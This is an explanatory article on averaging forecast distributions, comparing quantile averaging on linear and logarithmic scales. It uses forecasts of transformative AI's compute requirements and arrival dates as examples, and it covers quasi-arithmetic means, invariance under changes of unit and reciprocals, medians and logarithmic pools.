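# Choosing a linear or logarithmic scale when averaging forecasts of compute requirements and arrival dates

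## Forecast distributions and the two ways of averaging them

Pooling combines several forecasters' probability distributions into one. People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) pool distributions for two quantities in particular: how much computation it takes to train a transformative AI system, and the date such a system will arrive. Transformative AI is AI whose wide deployment would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution, as defined in Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*.

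One way to pool forecasts is to average the forecasters' quantiles, the values that the quantity stays at or below with a given probability. The result depends on whether one averages the values themselves or their logarithms, and for training compute the two results can differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Forecasts of dates involve a further choice, the year from which to count the waiting time.

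### Distributions, cumulative curves and quantiles

A probability distribution shows how far off a forecast may be, which a single number can't, by spreading a total probability of 100% over the possible values. Central banks and private forecasters now publish such distributions routinely, according to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026). The usual way to write one down is as a cumulative distribution function (CDF), a curve that gives the probability that the quantity is at or below each value. The curve starts near 0% on the left and climbs to 100% on the right, most steeply over the values the forecaster thinks most likely. Plotting its steepness gives the probability density, which for the normal distribution is a bell curve.

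Reading up from a value on the horizontal axis to the curve of a CDF gives the probability that the quantity falls at or below that value. The curve can also be read in reverse, from a probability on the vertical axis across to the curve and down to a value, which is called the quantile at that probability. The 50% quantile is the median. *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (Song, Wang and Kong, 2026) defines the quantile at level p as the smallest value y for which the probability of an outcome at or below y is at least p. Choosing the smallest value gives a single quantile even where the curve is flat at height p.

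Epoch AI published one forecast of the arrival of transformative AI in both forms. Read as probabilities, it gave 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. Read as quantiles, it gave 2025 at 10%, 2029 at the median and 2084 at 90%. These six numbers are points on a single curve. (They came from extrapolating trends, and Epoch AI did not offer them as its overall view.)

Hardly anyone can draw a whole probability distribution unaided, so people who collect forecasts ask for a few points on it. In the last quarter of 2018, the organisers of the Duke CFO survey asked respondents for a "worst case" for economic growth, with a 1-in-10 chance of something lower, and a "best case", with a 1-in-10 chance of something higher. These are the 10% and 90% quantiles. Another common set, mentioned in *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), is the 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95% quantiles. Quantiles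 also suit skewed quantities. Song and colleagues point to experiments in which people who looked at a skewed sample judged its median fairly well but put its mean too close to the median.

The collector then has to turn the points into a curve. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and took three pairs of year and probability from each respondent for each milestone. Half of the respondents were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and supplied the number of years. The other half were given time spans, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supplied the probabilities. Grace and colleagues treated each set of answers as three points on a CDF and fitted a gamma distribution, which covers quantities that cannot fall below zero and has a longer tail on the right. It has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually passes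 near the three points without hitting all of them. Beyond the outermost points, the curve's shape depends almost entirely on the choice of a gamma distribution.

### Averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles

With two forecasters there are two CDFs on the same axes, and two directions in which to average them. Probability averaging works vertically. At each value x, take the two probabilities and average them:

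F(x) = ½ [F₁(x) + F₂(x)]

Statisticians call the result the linear pool. Quantile averaging works horizontally. At each probability level p, take the two values and average those:

Q(p) = ½ [Q₁(p) + Q₂(p)]

An older name for averaging quantiles is Vincentization, after a 1912 paper by Vincent. With more forecasters, one takes the mean of all their quantiles at each probability level, or a weighted mean.

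Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, illustrate the difference with two bell curves centred at −0.15 and 0.15, each with a standard deviation (the usual measure of width) of 0.1. Probability averaging halves the height of each curve and adds them, so the pooled curve has two humps with a dip at zero. Quantile averaging shifts both curves to zero, so the pooled curve is a single bell as narrow as the originals.

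In this example, each forecaster gives about a 14% chance of an outcome within 0.05 of zero. The probability average also gives 14%, but the quantile average gives 38%. Quantile averaging puts the most probability in a region that neither forecaster favoured. In the upper tail, probability averaging gives a 10% chance of an outcome above 0.23, while quantile averaging gives a 10% chance of one above 0.13.

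Which curve is more sensible depends on why the forecasters disagree. If they hold rival theories and one is right, the outcome should land near one of the humps and is unlikely to fall in the middle. But if both are reading the same evidence with some error, and their errors partly cancel, the truth probably lies between their forecasts.

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013), the standard reference on the two directions of averaging, shows that both averages have the same mean and that the quantile average is sharper, meaning that it has the lower variance. In the example of the two bells, the standard deviation is 0.18 for the probability average and 0.10 for the quantile average. Quantile averaging also preserves the shape of the forecasts when they are all bell curves, and Wang and colleagues note that the same holds for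 any family whose members differ only in position and width.

Lichtendahl and his co-authors then tested both methods on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better, whether the probability average was overconfident or underconfident. Later results are mixed. In Taylor and Meng's review, some studies of electricity prices favoured quantile averaging and others favoured probability averaging, while a study of wave heights found little difference. Cooke and co-workers, who used experts' judgements from many fields, found probability averaging noticeably more accurate and warned that quantile averages tend to be too narrow. They acknowledged that quantile averaging is easier when a collector has only a few quantiles from each forecaster, because probability averaging requires filling in the rest of each curve first.

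Taylor and Meng treat the choice as empirical and propose averaging along a slanted line between the two directions, at an angle fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. That is good advice for electricity prices, but forecasters of transformative AI have no such record from which to fit the angle.

### Why people pool forecasts of compute and of dates

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe how widely forecast dates diverge. Early in 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s for AI that can do most economically valuable work. The latest large survey of researchers had a median of 2047 for a more demanding milestone, machines that outperform humans at every task. Some leaders of AI laboratories expected general AI within one to four years. Differing definitions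 explain part of the gap, but people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, also reached very different conclusions. Nobody can say which forecaster to trust until there are settled forecasts to score, and pooling the forecasts avoids having to pick one.

Forecasts of compute matter partly because forecasts of arrival dates depend on them. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations), the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. Epoch AI's model simulates many possible futures and, in each one, compares the FLOP available in a given year, adjusted for better algorithms, with the FLOP that transformative AI requires. The probability of arrival by that year is the share of futures in which the available FLOP exceeds the requirement. A higher estimate of the requirement therefore makes the forecast dates later.

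Estimates of the compute requirement vary widely. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses several biological comparisons. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. The animal brains of evolutionary history together performed perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, or 10⁴¹ FLOP in total, which is seventeen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more. Cotra gave most weight to estimates based on neural networks, but even their medians ranged from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how long a stretch of experience the system needs for each lesson. For comparison, the largest training run of 2019 used about 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030.

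The textbook case for pooling estimates involves a quantity much less uncertain than compute requirements. In 1906 Francis Galton collected 787 guesses at the weight of an ox, and, as Wang and colleagues recount, their average was very close to the true weight. The median guess was within nine pounds of it. Sensible guesses at an ox's weight do not differ by factors of a million, so it makes little difference whether one averages them on a linear or a logarithmic scale.

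### Logarithmic scales

The base-ten logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise ten to get it. The logarithm of 100 is 2 and that of 1,000 is 3. A linear axis places numbers by their size, and a logarithmic axis places them by their logarithm:

- Equal steps on a linear axis: 10, 20, 30, 40.
- Equal steps on a logarithmic axis: 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000.
- Halfway between 10 and 1,000: 505 on the linear axis, 100 on the logarithmic axis.

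Averaging 10 and 1,000 on the linear scale means averaging the values themselves, which gives the arithmetic mean, 505. Averaging them on the logarithmic scale means averaging their base-10 logarithms (1 and 3, giving 2) and converting back (10² = 100), which gives the geometric mean.

Forecasters of compute mostly think in factors, so their most common choice is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Epoch AI used one for how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal judge to tell a machine's writing from a person's, which is an input to its compute estimate. A poll of its staff gave a median of 53.1, a 15% quantile of 9.84 and an 85% quantile of 290. On a linear scale, the 15% quantile is 43 below the median and the 85% quantile is 237 above it. On a logarithmic scale, the two are almost equally far from the median, by factors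 of about 5.4 and 5.5.

As an example, we average the quantiles of two hypothetical forecasters' lognormal forecasts of the FLOP needed to train transformative AI, first on a linear scale and then on a logarithmic one.

| Quantile | Forecaster A (invented) | Forecaster B (invented) | Average on the linear scale | Average on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10²⁶ | 10³² | 5 × 10³¹ | 10²⁹ |
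| 50% | 10²⁸ | 10³⁴ | 5 × 10³³ | 10³¹ |
| 90% | 10³⁰ | 10³⁶ | 5 × 10³⁵ | 10³³ |

On the linear scale, the pool is essentially B's forecast cut in half, because A's values are a million times smaller and add almost nothing to the sum. The pooled median would barely change if A's median were 10²⁰ instead of 10²⁸. On the logarithmic scale, both forecasters count equally, and the pool is midway between them in orders of magnitude. The two pooled medians differ by a factor of 500, although the forecasts, weights and quantile-averaging method are the same in both columns.

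## How the scale enters when quantiles are averaged

Averaging quantiles means placing the forecasters' values on a scale and taking the midpoint. The pooled medians in the invented example differ by a factor of 500 because they are midpoints on different scales.

### Transform, average, convert back

To pool n forecasters whose weights w₁ to wₙ add up to one, choose a function g and do the following at each probability level p:

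1. Take each forecaster's quantile, Q₁(p) to Qₙ(p).
2. Apply g to each quantile.
3. Take the weighted average of the results.
4. Apply the inverse of g, which converts the average back to the original units.

In symbols:

Q(p) = g⁻¹[ w₁ g(Q₁(p)) + … + wₙ g(Qₙ(p)) ]

The function g must be continuous and either strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, so that it has an inverse. Each forecaster's quantile stays the same or rises as p increases, so the pooled value does too, and the result is a proper distribution. A decreasing g such as 1/x reverses the order of the values in step 2, and step 4 restores it.

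Three choices of g give the three classical means. For two equally weighted forecasters whose quantiles at some level are 10 and 1,000:

| g(x) | Transformed values | Their average | Converted back | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 and 1,000 | 505 | 505 | arithmetic mean |
| log₁₀ x | 1 and 3 | 2 | 100 | geometric mean |
| 1/x | 0.1 and 0.001 | 0.0505 | 19.8 | harmonic mean |

Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, a survey of ways to combine several numbers into one, gives the same formula and lists more cases. Setting g(x) = x^α gives a power mean, which is the arithmetic mean when α is 1, the harmonic mean when α is −1, and the geometric mean in the limit as α approaches 0. The linear and logarithmic scales are therefore two points on a continuous range. For any given set of unequal values, the power mean rises with α. For 10 and 1,000, it is 302.5 when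 α is ½ and 707 when α is 2.

Mathematicians call averages of this form quasi-arithmetic means. Kolmogorov and Nagumo proved independently in 1930 that an averaging rule must have this form, for some g, if it meets five requirements for any number of forecasters. The average must change continuously with the values and rise whenever any one of them rises. It must not depend on the order of the forecasters, and it must equal their shared value when they all agree. Replacing the values of some forecasters with those forecasters' own average must leave the overall average unchanged. Someone who accepts these requirements and averages the raw numbers has therefore also chosen a scale, g(x) = x.

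Marichal notes that the median of the forecasters' values is outside this family. An average in the family must rise when any one value rises, but raising the highest of three values leaves their median unchanged.

Different functions can represent the same scale. Grabisch, Marichal and colleagues (2010) state in *Aggregation Functions. Means* that two functions give the same average for all inputs exactly when one is a multiple of the other plus a constant. Logarithms to base 10, base 2 and base e are multiples of one another, so the choice of base does not affect the pooled forecast. This condition also explains most of the results on units and starting points below.

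### How far apart the two scales lie

The logarithmic average is never above the linear one. For two positive values a and b, the proof starts from the fact that a square can't be negative:

(√a − √b)² ≥ 0

Expanding the square gives a + b − 2√(ab) ≥ 0, so (a + b)/2 ≥ √(ab). The two sides are equal only when a = b.

For more forecasters and unequal weights, Grabisch and colleagues give a general test for comparing two scales f and g. If g is increasing, the average on f never exceeds the average on g if and only if the curve of g(x) plotted against f(x) bends upwards. Plotting x against log x gives an exponential curve, which bends upwards everywhere, so the average on the log scale never exceeds the average on the linear scale.

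The inequality holds at every probability level, whatever the forecasts and weights, so the CDF of the logarithmic pool lies on or to the left of the CDF of the linear pool. The logarithmic pool therefore gives at least as high a probability that the quantity is at or below any given threshold. Pooling compute requirements on the linear scale always gives requirements at least as high as pooling their logarithms, and pooling waiting times on the linear scale always gives arrival dates at least as late.

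For two equally weighted forecasters, a short formula gives the size of the gap. Suppose that at some probability level the lower forecaster gives a, and the higher one gives a value d orders of magnitude above it, 10^d × a. The linear average is a(1 + 10^d)/2. The logarithmic average is 10^(d/2) × a. Dividing the first by the second cancels a:

linear average ÷ logarithmic average = ½ [10^(d/2) + 10^(−d/2)]

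| Higher forecast ÷ lower forecast | d | Linear average ÷ logarithmic average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 500 |

When two forecasts differ by a factor of two, their averages on the linear and logarithmic scales differ by 6%. Once the forecasts differ by more than two orders of magnitude, the second term in the brackets is negligible, and every further two orders of magnitude multiply the ratio between the averages by ten.

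Unequal weights can greatly increase the ratio of the linear average to the logarithmic average. If the lower forecast is a, the higher forecast is d orders of magnitude above it, and the higher one has weight w, the ratio is (1 − w) × 10^(−wd) + w × 10^((1−w)d). For two invented forecasts six orders of magnitude apart, with a weight of a tenth on the higher one, the linear average is about 100,000a and the logarithmic average about 4a, a ratio of about 25,000. Cutting the higher forecast's weight from a half to a tenth divides the linear average by 5 and the logarithmic average by about 250. On the linear scale, the high forecast can therefore determine almost all of the average even when someone who doubts it gives it little weight.

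Averaging on a logarithmic scale has the opposite weakness, because very low values can change the result a lot. *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Forman and Peniwati, 1996) compares pairs of numbers that add up to 10. The arithmetic mean of each pair is 5, but the geometric mean falls as the lower number gets smaller. For 1 and 9 it is 3, for 0.1 and 9.9 it is about 1, and for 0.01 and 9.99 it is 0.32. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other values are. So if one forecaster puts a 10% chance on the event having already happened, and therefore gives a waiting time of zero at that level, the pooled 10% quantile is also zero.

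### Keeping the shape of the forecasts

When the distance d between two forecasters varies across probability levels, the scale changes the shape of the pooled distribution as well as its position. In an invented example, forecasters C and D both have lognormal distributions with a median of 100, but D is less certain.

| Quantile | Forecaster C (invented) | Forecaster D (invented) | Average on the linear scale | Average on the logarithmic scale |
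|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,500 | 3,160 |

In a lognormal distribution, the ratio of the median to the 10% quantile equals the ratio of the 90% quantile to the median. In the logarithmic pool both ratios are about 32. In the linear pool they are 18 and 55, so the linear pool of two lognormals is not lognormal.

Taylor and Meng credit the result on families whose members differ only in position and width to two Stanford psychologists, Thomas and Ross (1980), in *On appropriate procedures for combining probability distributions within the same family*. Statisticians call these location-scale families, and the quantiles of every member have the form

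Qᵢ(p) = mᵢ + sᵢ z(p)

where z(p) is a curve common to the whole family, mᵢ is the forecaster's shift and sᵢ the stretch. Averaging over forecasters gives the average shift plus the average stretch times the same z(p), which is another member of the family.

Lognormal distributions are shifted and stretched copies of one another on the log scale, but not on the linear scale. Averaging the logarithms of their quantiles therefore gives another lognormal, whose centre and width on the log scale are the averages of the forecasters' centres and widths. *Vincentization Revisited* (Genest, 1992) describes quantile averaging as convenient because it preserves the form of the distributions in this way, and gives mathematical conditions that single out quantile averaging.

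The result is often a reason to average lognormal forecasts on the logarithmic scale, but only when the forecasters' widths differ. Forecasters A and B in the earlier compute example had the same width in logarithms, so B's distribution is A's multiplied by a million, and the linear and logarithmic pools are both lognormal with that same width. Preserving the shape is therefore no reason to prefer either scale in that example. The same is true of exponential distributions, which describe waiting times with a constant hazard rate (the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet). They differ only by a constant factor, so every power mean of their quantiles gives another exponential distribution.

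For some families of distributions, averaging quantiles on either scale gives a distribution outside the family. Grace and colleagues, for example, fitted gamma distributions to their survey answers. Two gamma distributions with different shapes are not shifted and stretched copies of each other on either the linear or the logarithmic scale, so averaging their quantiles does not give another gamma distribution.

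The case for keeping the pool lognormal also depends on who chose that form. A forecaster who believes that many independent factors multiply together has a reason to expect a lognormal distribution, and a lognormal pool preserves that belief. But often the forecaster supplies only three quantiles and the collector fits the curve, so a lognormal pool preserves the collector's assumption instead.

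### The nearest distribution to all the forecasts

Quantile averaging also has an interpretation in terms of distance. The arithmetic mean of several numbers is the number with the smallest sum of squared distances from them. Grabisch and colleagues point out that the same holds on any scale: the average on scale g is the value r that minimises

w₁ [g(x₁) − g(r)]² + … + wₙ [g(xₙ) − g(r)]²

For the values 10 and 1,000 on the linear scale, the sum of squared distances is 490,050 for r = 505 and 818,100 for r = 100, so 505 is better. On the logarithmic scale, r = 100 is one order of magnitude from each value and gives a sum of 2, while r = 505 gives about 3, so 100 is better.

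Extending this from numbers to distributions takes one more step. Define the squared distance between two distributions as the squared difference between their transformed quantiles, averaged over all probability levels:

D² = ∫₀¹ [g(Q₁(p)) − g(Q₂(p))]² dp

This is the squared Wasserstein distance, measured on scale g. If each distribution is a pile of earth, it is the smallest possible average of the squared distances the grains travel when one pile is reshaped into the other. At each p, the quantile average minimizes the weighted sum of squared distances to the forecasters' quantiles, and its values never fall as p rises, so they form a valid distribution. The quantile average is therefore the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of squared Wasserstein distances from the forecasters' distributions.

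The choice of scale determines which disagreements count as equally large. The distance from 10 to 20 equals the distance from 1,010 to 1,020 on a linear scale, and the distance from 1,000 to 2,000 on a logarithmic scale. A linear scale suits temperatures on a spring day, but when informed people's forecasts of a quantity span ten orders of magnitude, it makes all disagreement among the lower forecasters negligible.

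The scale also determines which mean the pool preserves. Lichtendahl and his co-authors showed that averaging quantiles on the linear scale gives a distribution whose mean is the average of the forecasters' means. By the same argument, averaging on the logarithmic scale preserves the mean logarithm, and the mean of the quantity itself can be far lower than the average of the forecasters' means.

### Changes of unit and starting point

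Some choices of scale give different results when the same forecasts are expressed in different units, which most people would regard as a defect. Marichal classifies measurements by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. On a ratio scale, used for mass, length or duration, the unit is arbitrary, so multiplying every number by the same positive constant doesn't change what the numbers mean. On an interval scale the zero is arbitrary too. The usual example is temperature, where converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32.

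An average should give the same result whether one converts units before or after averaging. The geometric mean fails this test for temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The geometric mean of 10°C and 40°C is 20°C, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 50°F and 104°F, whose geometric mean is 72.1°F, or 22.3°C. The arithmetic mean gives 25°C and 77°F, which are the same temperature.

A relabelling leaves the average on scale g unaffected exactly when g of the relabelled value is a constant multiple of g(x) plus a constant, which is the condition for the two functions to represent the same scale.

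- Multiplying by c: log(cx) = log x + log c, and (cx)^α = c^α × x^α. The geometric mean and all the power means pass.
- Adding c: x + c passes, and so does e^(αx), because e^(α(x+c)) = e^(αc) × e^(αx). But log(x + c) is not a multiple of log x plus a constant, so the geometric mean fails.

Nagumo proved that, among averages of this form, only the geometric mean and the power means keep their results under every change of unit, and that only the arithmetic mean and the exponential means, which use g(x) = e^(αx), keep theirs under every change of starting point. The arithmetic mean, which is the power mean with exponent 1, is the only average in both groups, so it is the only choice for a quantity whose unit and zero are both matters of convention.

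The condition on units rules out some scales that analysts might use, such as g(x) = log(1 + x), which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. On this scale, waiting times of 10 and 1,000 years average to 103.9 years. Converting them to months before averaging gives 100.3 years.

The exponential means change with the unit of time unless α is converted too. With α = −0.03, the function e^(αx) is the present value of one dollar received after x years at a 3% annual discount rate, so the pool averages present values. For invented waiting times of 10 and 50 years, it gives 24.3 years. Counting both from a date ten years earlier gives 34.3 years, which is the same date. Restating the waiting times in months while keeping α at −0.03 gives 11.9 years, but also converting the rate from 3% per year to 0.25% per month gives 24.3 years again.

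As that example shows, the theorem covers only formulas that stay fixed while the data change units or starting point. If an analyst has a reason to pick a particular constant, such as a discount rate, and converts it along with the data, the answer does not change.

The geometric mean of dates depends on the starting date. Taking logarithms of calendar years makes little sense, since the year zero is a convention. Taking logarithms of years since a named date is consistent, provided everyone uses the same date. For example, the geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 is 100. If the zero moves 1,000 units lower, the values become 1,010 and 2,000, their geometric mean is 1,421, and subtracting the 1,000 again gives 421. As the zero moves further back, the result approaches the arithmetic mean, 505. Whether to use logarithms for dates therefore depends on whether there is a good reason to fix a particular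 starting date.

Forman and Peniwati make the same distinction, allowing both the arithmetic and the geometric mean for data with a true zero but only the arithmetic mean for data with an arbitrary zero.

### A rate and its reciprocal

Many quantities can be described equally well by a number or its reciprocal. For example, a forecaster can give the average number of years until an event or the expected number of events per year. Suppose two forecasters believe in constant hazard rates of 10% and 1% per year, which correspond to average waits of 10 and 100 years. Averaging the rates gives 5.5% per year, or a wait of 18 years. Averaging the waits gives 55 years, or a rate of 1.8% per year. The geometric mean gives the same forecast either way, a rate of 3.2% per year and a wait of 32 years.

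For two equally weighted forecasters, the arithmetic mean divided by the harmonic mean is the square of the ratio in the formula above. Averaging a quantity gives the arithmetic mean, and averaging its reciprocal and then inverting gives the harmonic mean. These differ by a factor of 3 when the forecasters are one order of magnitude apart, as these two are, and by a factor of about 250,000 when they are six orders of magnitude apart.

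The geometric mean is consistent under reciprocals because log(1/x) = −log x. No other power mean is, because x^(−α) is not a multiple of x^α plus a constant. If an average must be consistent under both reciprocals and changes of unit, only the geometric mean qualifies. Both requirements are needed, since the other power means fail only the first and the scale g(x) = (log x)³ fails only the second. Taking the reciprocal of a whole distribution also swaps the probability levels, so the 10% quantile of the waiting time is the reciprocal of the 90% quantile of the rate.

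Aczél and Saaty reached this conclusion for a different purpose in *Procedures for synthesizing ratio judgements* (1983). Saaty had devised the analytic hierarchy process, a decision-making method in which people judge how many times more important one option is than another. A person who judges A to be 4 times as important as B must also judge B to be a quarter as important as A. If one judge rates A as 4 times as important as B and another rates it as a quarter as important, the arithmetic mean is 2.125, so the group apparently favours A. But the ratios of B to A are ¼ and 4, which have the same arithmetic mean, so the group apparently favours B as well. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions.

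As Forman and Peniwati state the theorem, only the geometric mean meets three conditions: pooling the reciprocals of the judges' ratios gives the reciprocal of the pooled ratio, judges who all give the same ratio get that ratio back, and multiplying every judge's ratio by t multiplies the pooled ratio by t.

Aczél (1984), in *On weighted synthesis of judgements*, extended the analysis to judges with unequal weights and got broadly similar results. Aczél and Roberts (1989), in *On the possible merging functions*, surveyed a wider range of measurement types and found many cases where the conditions allow only the arithmetic mean, and even more where they allow only the geometric mean.

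Whether the condition on reciprocals matters depends on the quantity. People quote hazard rates and waiting times interchangeably, so an answer that depends on which one a forecaster wrote down is hard to defend. Few people use the reciprocal of a compute requirement, so the case for logarithms there has to rest more on the shape of the forecasts and on which disagreements count as equally large.

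### Consistency and the purpose of the average

Computer engineers argued over the same choice when comparing the speeds of machines. *How not to lie with statistics*, a paper on summarising benchmark results, recommends the geometric mean for normalised times, meaning times divided by those on a reference machine. Suppose machine X runs one program in 1 second and another in 1,000 seconds, while machine Y takes 10 seconds and 100 seconds. Relative to X, Y's times are 10 and 0.1, with an arithmetic mean of about 5, so Y seems five times slower. Relative to Y, X's times are 0.1 and 10, so X seems five times slower. The geometric mean is 1 whichever machine is the reference.

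But X needs 1,001 seconds to run both programs and Y needs 110, so a user with both programs to run should buy Y. The geometric mean consistently rates the machines as equal, which is wrong for this user. The arithmetic mean of the actual times is the one that matters here because it is proportional to the total running time.

A consistent averaging method can still favour the option that most people think is worse. In an example from Forman and Peniwati, two of three people judge option A twice as good as option B, and the third judges B 99 times as good as A. The geometric mean of the three ratios favours B by 2.9 to 1. The arithmetic mean of the B-to-A ratios would favour B by about 33 to 1, so the geometric mean reduces the effect of an extreme judgement without removing it.

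The conditions on units, starting points and reciprocals can therefore eliminate some scales, but where several remain, the choice depends on how the consequences vary with the quantity. If a cost is proportional to the quantity, as an electricity bill is to the energy used, someone who wants the average cost should average the quantity itself. If the consequences depend on the quantity's order of magnitude, logarithms are the better choice. This can be true of compute requirements. If the compute available for training grows by a constant factor every year, each extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays the arrival date by the same amount. Averaging requirements on the logarithmic scale then gives the same result as averaging the corresponding arrival dates on the linear scale.

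## Pooling rules that give the same answer on every scale

Someone with no good reason to prefer a linear or a logarithmic scale can look for a pooling rule that gives the same result on both. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) uses earthquake severity as an example. If the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale were arbitrary, an average of experts' estimates would mean nothing apart from the chosen scale. The median needs only an ordering, which is the same on both scales.

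Whole distributions allow a similar test. Relabel the axis with an increasing function g, so that x becomes g(x), for instance log x. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance that the requirement is at or below 10²⁸ FLOP also gives a 30% chance that its base-ten logarithm is at or below 28. If F is the CDF on the old axis and G the CDF on the new one, then

G(g(x)) = F(x)

A rule is scale-free if pooling first and relabelling afterwards gives the same curve as relabelling first and pooling afterwards.

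### Pooling one threshold at a time

Averaging probabilities gives the same answer on every scale. At a threshold x on the old axis, the pooled probability is w₁F₁(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x). At the matching threshold g(x) on the new axis, it is w₁G₁(g(x)) + … + wₙGₙ(g(x)), which is equal because Gᵢ(g(x)) = Fᵢ(x) for every forecast i. Relabelling the axis changes only the distances between thresholds, and the formula doesn't use those distances.

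The same proof covers a larger family, which Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, call generalised linear pools:

h(F(x)) = w₁ h(F₁(x)) + … + wₙ h(Fₙ(x))

Here h transforms the probabilities on the vertical axis, whereas a choice of scale transforms the values on the horizontal axis. Setting h(p) = p gives probability averaging, and setting h(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)], the logarithm of the odds, gives the geometric mean of odds. If two forecasters give 20% and 1% for arrival by some date, their odds are 1:4 and 1:99. The geometric mean of these odds is about 1:20, or 4.8%, while probability averaging gives 10.5%. Changing the scale used for dates changes neither answer.

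The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to low probabilities, which becomes a defect when one of them is zero. If one forecaster gives zero probability to every date before 2030, the pooled probability of those dates is also zero, whatever the others forecast.

### The median of the forecasters' curves

A collector can also take the median of either the forecasters' probabilities at each threshold or their quantiles at each probability level. Hora and colleagues showed in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013) that the two methods agree under certain conditions, and Taylor and Meng proved that they agree for any odd number of forecasters.

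Suppose three forecasters each give a probability that the quantity is at or below x, and the median of these probabilities is at least p. Then at least two of the forecasters give a probability of p or more, so their p-quantiles are at or below x, and so is the median of the three p-quantiles. Each step also holds in reverse, so taking the median of the probabilities gives the same curve as taking the median of the quantiles. Changing the scale keeps values in order, so the curve is the same on every scale.

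With an even number of forecasters, there is a middle pair instead of a single middle value. Averaging the two middle probabilities at each threshold still gives the same answer on every scale, but averaging the two middle values at each probability level is quantile averaging, so the answer depends on the scale. Dietrich and List mention other options, such as always taking the lower of the pair.

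The median also has a democratic justification, because it is the only value that one majority judges not too high and another majority judges not too low. It also resists outliers. A few guesses of a million pounds would hardly have moved the median in Galton's ox contest.

The drawback of this resistance is that the median ignores most of what the outer forecasters said. If three forecasters' curves have the same shape and differ only in position, the median curve is the middle forecaster's curve.

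Medians of related quantities can also be inconsistent with each other. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate productivity, employment and GDP, and each expert's GDP is the product of the other two estimates. The median productivity times the median employment is €2,756 billion, but the median GDP is €2,900 billion. With arithmetic means, the product is €3,090 billion and the mean GDP is about €3,016 billion. The geometric means agree, at about €3,004 billion, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Forecasters who multiply several factors to estimate a compute requirement therefore lose this consistency if they use medians instead of averaging on a logarithmic scale.

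### The logarithmic pool and the sum of its weights

The logarithmic pool multiplies the forecasters' probability densities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result to total one:

f(x) ∝ f₁(x)^w₁ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ

Densities do change under relabelling, because they measure probability per unit of the axis. On the axis g(x), a density f(x) becomes f(x)/g′(x), where g′ is the slope of g. Write k for the sum of the weights and pool on the new axis:

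1. Divide each forecaster's density by g′(x).
2. Raise each to its weight and multiply. The slopes collect into a single factor, 1/g′(x)^k.
3. Multiply by g′(x) to return to the old axis, which leaves g′(x)^(1−k) times the original product.

A weighted geometric mean of forecast densities is the same on every scale if the weights sum to one. If they sum to some other number k, the result depends on the scale. For example, the slope of ln x is 1/x, so pooling on the logarithmic scale multiplies the linear-scale result by x^(k−1) before normalization.

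Letting the weights sum to more than one makes the pooled forecast more extreme, which offsets the caution of experts who each have only part of the evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on forming and combining beliefs, gives an example with a coin whose bias is completely unknown. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each raises the probability of heads on the next flip from 1/2 to 2/3. If both saw the same flip, 2/3 is the right pooled answer. If they saw different flips, the right answer is 3/4, but any average of their forecasts is still 2/3. The thesis also reports that Satopää and co-workers found weights summing to 2 performed well on real forecasts.

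Suppose two forecasters have exponential distributions for the waiting time until some event, with means of 10 and 100 years. Their densities are proportional to e^(−x/10) and e^(−x/100). With a weight of 1 each, their product is proportional to e^(−0.11x), which is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/0.11 = 9.1 years. Multiplying the densities on the logarithmic scale instead adds a factor of x, and x e^(−0.11x) gives a gamma distribution with a mean of 2/0.11 = 18.2 years.

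| Weights | Scale | Pooled mean (years) | Pooled median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ each | either | 18.2 | 12.6 |
| 1 each | linear | 9.1 | 6.3 |
| 1 each | logarithmic | 18.2 | 15.3 |

The linear-scale result with a weight of 1 each is shorter than both forecasters' means. This can be reasonable, despite looking absurd, depending on what the forecasters learned. Their evidence can only be added up relative to a prior, the distribution they would have held without that evidence. Pooling with weights that sum to 2 and no stated prior amounts to assuming a flat prior, and a prior that is flat in years is not flat in the logarithm of years.

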